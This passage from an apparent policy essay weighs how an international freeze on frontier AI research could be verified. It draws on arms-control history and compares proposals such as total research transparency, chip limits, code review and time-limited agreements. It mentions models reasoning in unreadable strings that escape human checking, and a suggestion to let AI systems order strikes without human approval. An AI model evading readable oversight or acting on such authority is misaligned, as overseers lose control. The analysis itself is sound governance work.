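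The first public sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

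Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to weaken him while they were negotiating the end of the Cold War. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and no government imposed a serious penalty.

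This history gives reason to doubt two assumptions in the earlier calculations. One is that the benefits of an agreement end when a violation is discovered. In the Soviet case, other governments knew about the violation but decided they had more important business with the Soviet Union.

The other assumption is that each member of a secret team has a 1 percent chance a year of exposing it. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If 300 people understood enough of the programme to expose it properly, that is one exposure in 4,500 person-years, or about 0.02 percent a year. At that rate, a secret AI project would need about 1,900 informed members, rather than 44, to reach the illustrative detection probability of 0.35. A single case and a guess of 300 cannot establish the true rate, and scientists in a more open country would find it easier to talk. Still, the rate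 in a closed state may be far below 1 percent.

Iraq is another case in which much depended on one person. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered the programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Soviet scientists had a motive much like the insurance motive for secret AI research. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running an offensive programme too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but the convention gave Soviet officials no way to check.

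A research freeze could have more safeguards than the Biological Weapons Convention has, including rewards for informants, interviews and chip tracking. The convention still has value because it makes biological weapons harder for any government to defend or acknowledge. Its members tried and failed to add inspections in the 1990s, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

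### The gas centrifuge

Uranium enrichment shows how a better technique can shrink a facility that inspectors once found easily. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs. During the Second World War the United States concentrated this isotope by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The main building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning the gas very fast in a narrow cylinder, which forces the heavier isotope towards the wall.

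The difference in power use is very large. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. The table assumes a plant does this much work in a year.

| Method | Electricity per unit of work | Average power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kilowatt-hours | 1,400 kilowatts |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kilowatt-hours | 29 kilowatts |

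The centrifuge plant would draw about as much power as two dozen H100s. Older centrifuges use more power, but even that is easy to hide among ordinary industry.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear physicist R. Scott Kemp studied how this change affected efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret, but the basic design was already known. Kemp concludes that many countries could now build simple centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help. Export controls can delay such a country but not reliably stop it. He therefore thinks the spread of nuclear weapons depends mainly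 on whether governments want them.

An Iranian opposition group exposed the secret centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed another near Qom in 2009, before it began operating. But North Korea kept a centrifuge hall hidden at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, until November 2010, when it showed the hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Its engineers told him the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges.

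Controls on enrichment became weaker but not useless. A centrifuge plant still needs uranium, so inspectors can track the material even when they cannot find the machines. Most countries that could build centrifuges have also chosen not to make a bomb. A register of chips could serve the same purpose as uranium accounting, provided few chips were missing from it when it began.

The comparison overstates the time available. Power use fell about 48-fold between the two methods, but the change took several decades. If training methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about as much in three and a half years. A bomb also requires a minimum amount of uranium, however skilled the engineers are, while nobody has found an equivalent minimum number of chips for a dangerous AI.

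### Ideas that spread slowly

Weapons have been easier to control because a design is hard to use without experience. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. They suggest that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, much of this knowledge would disappear and later designers would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

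British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. Even so, the secrecy rules in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 delayed Britain's own bomb by cutting off further cooperation, and Britain did not test one until 1952.

Libya had less experience and did worse. It bought centrifuge designs and parts from Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network and ordered components for about 10,000 machines, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in 2003. The United States has lost some of its own knowledge. When it began refurbishing an old warhead in the 2000s, engineers struggled to make a material code-named Fogbank because few records of the process survived and most of the people who had made it had left.

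Secrecy has worked less well for ideas that need little equipment or practice. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and soon published it. American export law treated encryption software as a weapon, but programmers spread it anyway, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

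AI research includes both kinds of knowledge. A new way to arrange a model's layers may be a few lines of code that a competent stranger can test, much like an encryption method. Keeping a training run stable on tens of thousands of chips depends more on experience, as bomb design does, and some of that skill might fade during a long freeze. A shortage of chips would add to that loss, because engineers could not practise large runs.

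But AI can preserve skills in a way that weapons laboratories could not. A model trained on a company's code, experiment logs and internal discussions may retain some of the engineers' judgement after they leave. Anyone who steals the model can copy it in hours, while Britain needed years to rebuild what its scientists had helped to make at Los Alamos.

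## Proposals for holding an agreement when ideas cannot be policed

Governments that cannot reliably find secret research can try to make it less useful. They can publish every discovery, so that nobody gains by keeping one secret, or keep chips scarce, so that a hidden method has little to run on. They can refuse to run unknown methods on the chips they monitor. They can also design the agreement to tighten as methods improve, or to achieve its purpose before secret research catches up.

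### Publishing the research

The most radical proposal is "total research transparency", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo named buying time as the plan's first principle and research transparency as its second.

Companies would be allowed to train new models and run experiments only in special research data centres. They would still own these sites, but American and Chinese equipment would record what the chips did. The records would go into two stores. One would hold what has to stay secret, mainly the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and no human could look inside. The other would hold code, experiment logs and the written reasoning of AI systems, and anyone could request material from it. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the sites to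 run experiments on unfinished models.

A cap of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would protect a model's weights. At that speed a model of 10^15 bytes would take 32 years to leave the site, but one of 10^12 bytes would take only 12 days. A ten-page description of a new training method would take a fraction of a second, so the cap would not stop ideas from leaving.

The plan is meant to remove the usual reward for a discovery, which is a lead over competitors who don't have it. For example, many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check what a model is planning. A company might gain an advantage by developing models that reason in unreadable strings of numbers instead. If competitors could copy the technique at once, the company would have much less reason to pay for the work or accept the danger.

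Openness would also raise the chance of detecting a breach inside a declared data centre. A METR employee argues this on the blog Planned Obsolescence, after running a months-long assessment of the risk that companies lose control of their models. METR had to justify in advance why each question mattered, and the companies could remove what they liked from the results. In one exercise, a single METR employee spent three weeks hiding what he knew even from his own manager. If the research were public, thousands of outsiders could look for violations, including researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive.

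Publication is less certain to slow research down. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that whoever uses a discovery first still profits before the others catch up. Publishing can also attract talent, as it did for DeepMind and the early OpenAI. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, found that point compelling and conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

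Plan A does include such regulation. Governments would see each other's research, ban methods they found too dangerous, and let most improvement come from adding chips. The critic who invented the example of the Indian company expected this to halve the pace at best.

Publication also can't be reversed. If a new method turned out to make freely downloadable models dangerous, governments could not recall the method or the models. Publication would be politically difficult too, because AI companies would lose most of the value of their secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Forethought adds that if the agreement later collapsed, China would start the race in a much stronger position than it has today.

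### What would leak to a secret project

The obvious objection to publishing research is that a violator can read it too. The scenario compares total transparency with two more secretive regimes and roughly estimates what share of progress in methods would reach secret projects under each.

| Regime | What may leave the research site | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some training data | 67% |
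| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, finished models, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |

The figure for total transparency is below 100 percent because some progress consists of huge training datasets, which would stay on the site. Filtered transparency still leaks almost half, because researchers remember the methods when they go home. The authors say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

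They answer the objection by arguing that keeping methods secret from a determined state is extremely difficult, so not developing dangerous methods is the better protection. A simple calculation supports this argument up to a point. If legal methods improve by a factor of G and a share f of that progress leaks, a secret project improves by a factor of about G^f.

| Total improvement in legal methods | Gain to a secret project at 67% leakage | At 47% | At 14% |
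|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 22 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

A violator gains less under complete openness with twofold progress than under near-total isolation with hundredfold progress. But at any given rate of progress, a violator gains more under openness. The authors accept this drawback because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and think outside experts would help governments make better decisions.

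One participant in the debate wanted the opposite policy, criminal penalties for spreading new methods, arguing that most breakthroughs, including the transformer, became influential because their inventors gave them away. A defender of the scenario saw some benefit in this but feared it would also stop people from openly discussing how dangerous AI systems are.

Governments could also influence which methods companies develop. Under the scenario's proposal, companies would favour methods that help only at large scale, or that depend on huge datasets or special hardware, because a small secret project could read about them but not use them. This looks feasible because Gundlach and colleagues found that two compute-dependent innovations account for most of the past gain. But nobody has tried to steer a whole field this way, and regulators would have to predict how methods behave at untested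 scales.

### Half a million hidden chips against 200 million

Plan A's main protection against leaks is that a secret project would have far less computing power than the legal industry. In the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating, the AI Futures Project assumes that a secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of those work on AI research, so the secret project has 1/200 of the legal industry's research compute. When a reader asked why the project would need more than ten years for work that the legal industry could finish in about one, the reply was that compute drives progress and the project would have very little of it.

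In suggestions for further work on its *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion (the stage at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors) would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1/200 of the compute would go about 60 times slower, with a range of roughly 18 to 120. Leaked methods would shorten the delay. The calculation also extends an uncertain estimate far beyond the tenfold cut it was made for.

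The assumption of 500,000 hidden chips may be too low, since it is below Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling into China. A reader of the AI Futures Project's suggestions pointed out that the scenario's own analysis gives a median of 1.5 million chips for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. With that many chips, the same rough calculation gives a slowdown of about 26 times instead of 60.

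The 200 million legal chips create their own danger, because they would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement broke down. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls them "dry tinder". In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, Davidson calculates that one starting in 2033 would be 25 times faster than without the plan, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks if it started in 2033, or less than a day if it started in 2040, which would leave too little time for diplomacy.

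Publication adds to the stock of known but unused methods. Regulators can forbid companies to use a published method, but everyone still knows it. A government that left the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once and run them on its declared chips.

Plan A tries to deter cheating by threatening to destroy the violator's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running.

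Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because both sides would lose their data centres, and probably their chip factories and robots too. Each country would have only a reserve of stored chips left, in proportion to what it owned before the agreement. China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much, so punishing an American violation would weaken its position in the race that followed. Davidson suggests governments could let AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy.

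### Limiting chips and letting research continue

Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A. Governments would ban new fabs and stop compute from growing, while AI improved slowly through better methods. The looser version behind the estimate of 15 to 30 years would rely on the shortage of chips to limit the pace of research, without further rules.

The AI Futures Project calls a version that limits compute instead of methods "more enforceable" than its main plan. Inspectors would only have to find chips, fabs and lithography machines, and would not have to judge whether a given experiment was forbidden. A government also gains less from secret research when open research is legal, because it has to discover something the rest of the world has not. There would also be far less compute available for a race, so the agreement could fail without setting off an extremely fast one.

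The main objection is that better methods make hidden chips more powerful too. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and everybody can use them. After about five and a half years, 500,000 hidden chips would have as much effective compute as 200 million had at the start. If governments cut the legal stock tenfold and research slowed sixfold, as the project's estimate suggests, reaching that level would take about 33 years. The cut would also multiply the hidden chips' share of the world's compute by ten, which matters if their owner mainly wants to be ahead of its rivals.

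Davidson proposes three ways to limit what a cheater can gain from hidden chips: better security at AI companies, a preference for methods that need large scale, and software tailored so closely to the legal projects' hardware that it runs badly on anything else. Each would bring back some of the control over research that the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

Another objection is that a shortage of chips could make AI less safe. Developers may turn to smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read, instead of reaching the same level of ability with large models that reason in readable text. Davidson considers this a serious drawback, but expects that people will have to learn to make such models safe sooner or later.

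He is unsure which plan is safer but leans towards limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments find they cannot trust models built with the new methods, they can bring more chips into use. If they start with more chips and then find they cannot monitor them, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories, and the owners would resist.

A limit on chips would also have to cover chip design and manufacturing research. One of the scenario's alternatives is a full shutdown of AI development in which fabs keep expanding slowly. A participant in *AI 2040 Plan A* called this a mistake because decades of better chips would make any later race much faster. The same participant expected hidden stocks to shrink during a long ban, as chips wore out, owners sold them to buy-back programmes and more insiders had the chance to report them. New sources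 of supply could make the stocks grow again. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025, and that the Chinese government wants it to make working chips by 2028. If it does, inspectors could no longer rely on ASML's delivery records to count the world's EUV machines.

### Keeping secret methods off declared chips

Even if inspectors cannot stop a discovery, they can stop its owner from using it on the largest clusters. Scher proposes that anyone who wants to train a model on a monitored cluster should first submit all the code. Reviewers, preferably automated ones that keep trade secrets private, would check that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. An unfamiliar and relevant algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

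The idea exploits a weakness in most secret projects. Such projects may invent a method on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would already be monitoring most of the chips needed to exploit it. Suppose a country has 20 million declared chips and 500,000 hidden ones, and its scientists secretly make training ten times more efficient. Using the method on every chip would add the equivalent of about 185 million chips, while using it only on the hidden ones would add 4.5 million. The discovery would therefore lose nearly all its value even if inspectors never found the laboratory.

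Improvements can also come from training data, and a review of the code might miss them. Scher proposes that developers log their data for inspectors, and suggests rules such as a limit on training with text written by other AI systems. There are techniques for proving which data went into a model, but they are not ready for use in a treaty. An agreement could also restrict declared chips to a list of approved models, so that a government could not train a model in secret and then run millions of copies on those chips. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

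None of this affects a project that both discovers and uses its methods on hidden chips, because it never has to submit its code to anyone. How much that matters depends on the number of chips. In the earlier example, training a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP. With existing methods, that would take almost 800 years on 1,000 hidden H100s, so their owner would badly need the monitored clusters. A project with 500,000 would need about 19 months and could manage without them.

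The review also stops working once a government expels the inspectors.

Reviewers need a complete record of known methods to recognise an unknown one, so the proposal fits well with publication. If all legal research were public, an unexplained method could come only from concealed research. But a published breakthrough would pass the check unless regulators had specifically banned it.

### Limits that fall as methods improve

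An agreement can lower its limits on compute as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed for training runs. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at T₀ should be T₀/g^t after t years.

If the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover equipment that ordinary people own. The table shows how long two limits from the 2025 draft, 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100 equivalents for an undeclared cluster, could keep falling before they became very strict. The slowest rate assumes that research would otherwise produce a threefold gain each year, but that scarce chips slow it sixfold.

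| Yearly gain in methods | Years until the training ceiling falls to 10^22 FLOP | Years until the cluster limit falls to one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the ceiling fell to 10^22 FLOP, it would forbid every run that now needs approval under the draft, including medical runs unless the inspectorate granted an exception. Registering every H100 in the world would be hard, and the next reduction would require inspectors to register gaming computers too. Repeatedly lowering the limits is therefore practical for long only if something else slows research.

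Officials would also have to know g. If they assumed that the efficiency of methods doubles each year when it actually triples, the ceiling would be five times too high after four years. Assuming the fastest plausible rate would be safer, but would shut down a lot of harmless work. The adjustment would also miss any secret method.

Plan A relies on a ceiling on what models can do, and the two governments would raise it together at the same rate. This accounts for better methods automatically, since a model that is too capable breaks the rule however little compute it needed. But inspectors can test only the models they have, and no test can yet establish the most a model can do.

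### Agreements that finish their work early

If an agreement is likely to weaken, its members can plan to finish with it first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives three reasons to complete the agreement's work within a decade or two:

- Agreements lapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in less than three years.
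- Hidden chips have time to work. Alexander writes that governments could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a rival with the other 1.5 percent would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.
- Training gets cheaper. Once a university's hardware is enough for a dangerous model, no government can be confident that its rivals are obeying.

Under Plan A, the two countries would let AI reach about the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then pause. They would use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. The proposal would reduce the temptation to cheat mainly by giving a violator less time to profit from a secret project.

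A known end date can also increase the temptation to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state obeys because it would otherwise lose the future benefits of the deal, and fewer of those benefits remain as the end approaches. The table shows how likely detection must be in any one year to deter secret research when an agreement has limited time left. It extends the earlier illustration, in which an endless agreement was worth 10 and success stayed secret.

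| Time left in the agreement | Detection probability needed | Needed if scarce chips cut the gain from success to a third |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 years | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | Deterrence fails | 0.51 |

The payoffs are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the problem by leaving out the possibility of renewal. If both governments expect a new agreement to follow, they still have something to lose. It is still plausible that no inspectorate could deter secret research in the agreement's last five years if chips were plentiful, but that a good one might if they were scarce.

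An agreement can end when its members reach a goal instead of on a fixed date. The AI Futures Project lists several conditions that would let AI development resume after a long halt, including progress in making AI safe, reliable lie detectors and ways of making people more intelligent. Nobody would know the end date in advance, but governments might disagree about whether a condition had been met, and the one with the most to gain from resuming would probably be the first to conclude that it had.

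Some people see no need to hurry. One participant in the debate thought that the world would probably become more peaceful and democratic over a century, as Europe has since 1926, and would then handle AI better. Whether to plan for ten years or a hundred depends on whether the world is likely to improve faster than the agreement decays. The history of arms control supports Alexander's view on how long agreements last. It is weaker evidence about an agreement that had physically dismantled the industry it restricted, because a government that left would need years to rebuild before it could gain anything.

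### Banning both halves anyway

Inspectors would miss some forbidden research, but a ban could still be worthwhile if it stopped most such research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort by at least 90 percent, mostly because people would obey the law rather than because of inspections.

A ban also helps people who look for secret projects, partly because secrecy becomes evidence of a violation. If research is legal, an employee who learns of a secret programme may have no crime to report, and a judge has no grounds for a search warrant.

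The serious objection is that honest countries stand still while a cheat moves ahead. How far ahead depends on how fast the secret research goes. Suppose methods would improve threefold a year without a ban. After ten years, a secret project working at a tenth of that pace would have methods three times better than everyone else's. With 500,000 chips against 200 million, it would still have less than 1 percent of the world's effective compute. At half the normal pace, its methods would be 243 times better and its effective compute would be about 60 percent of everyone else's. Freezing both chip factories and AI research is therefore likely to work against a small or slow secret project, but unlikely to work against a large state programme in which AI systems do much of the research.

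In both cases, each half of the ban makes the other easier to enforce, so governments may reasonably adopt a research ban that they could not defend on its own. The research ban would still have drawbacks, including surveillance of researchers and penalties for work that might have been harmless.

The AI Futures Project takes a full shutdown seriously but prefers Plan A. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that a shutdown would be unstable and would attract too little support, since it offers people none of the wealth that safer AI could bring. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a shutdown. He expects that researchers who use AI to make AI safe would probably reach wrong answers and carry on regardless. But he thinks attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade governments to stop completely.

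### The proposals compared

Governments could combine most of these proposals, but publication conflicts with a research ban because it spreads the new methods that the ban is meant to prevent.

| Proposal | What inspectors must verify | What stays unverified | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all research | That declared data centres record everything, and that companies obey bans on dangerous methods | Research on hidden chips | A published method that works on few chips, or regulators who fail to slow progress |
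| Limit chips and let research continue | Fabs, lithography machines and the location of chips | All research, and chips that were never registered | Rapid progress in methods despite scarce chips, or a large hidden stock |
| Review training for unknown methods | All code and data for large runs on declared chips | Methods that a project both finds and uses on hidden chips | A hidden cluster large enough to manage alone, or the expulsion of inspectors |
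| Lower the limits as methods improve | Ever smaller clusters, and the true rate of progress | Methods that nobody has disclosed | Limits that reach consumer hardware |
| End the agreement after a set time or achievement | Compliance up to the last day, and whether members have met the goal | Preparations for the period afterwards | Cheating as the end approaches, or failure to make AI safe in time |
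| Ban both chip progress and research | Chips, declared laboratories and the work of known researchers | Small teams, especially those that use AI instead of people | A large state programme with hidden chips, or the loss of public support |
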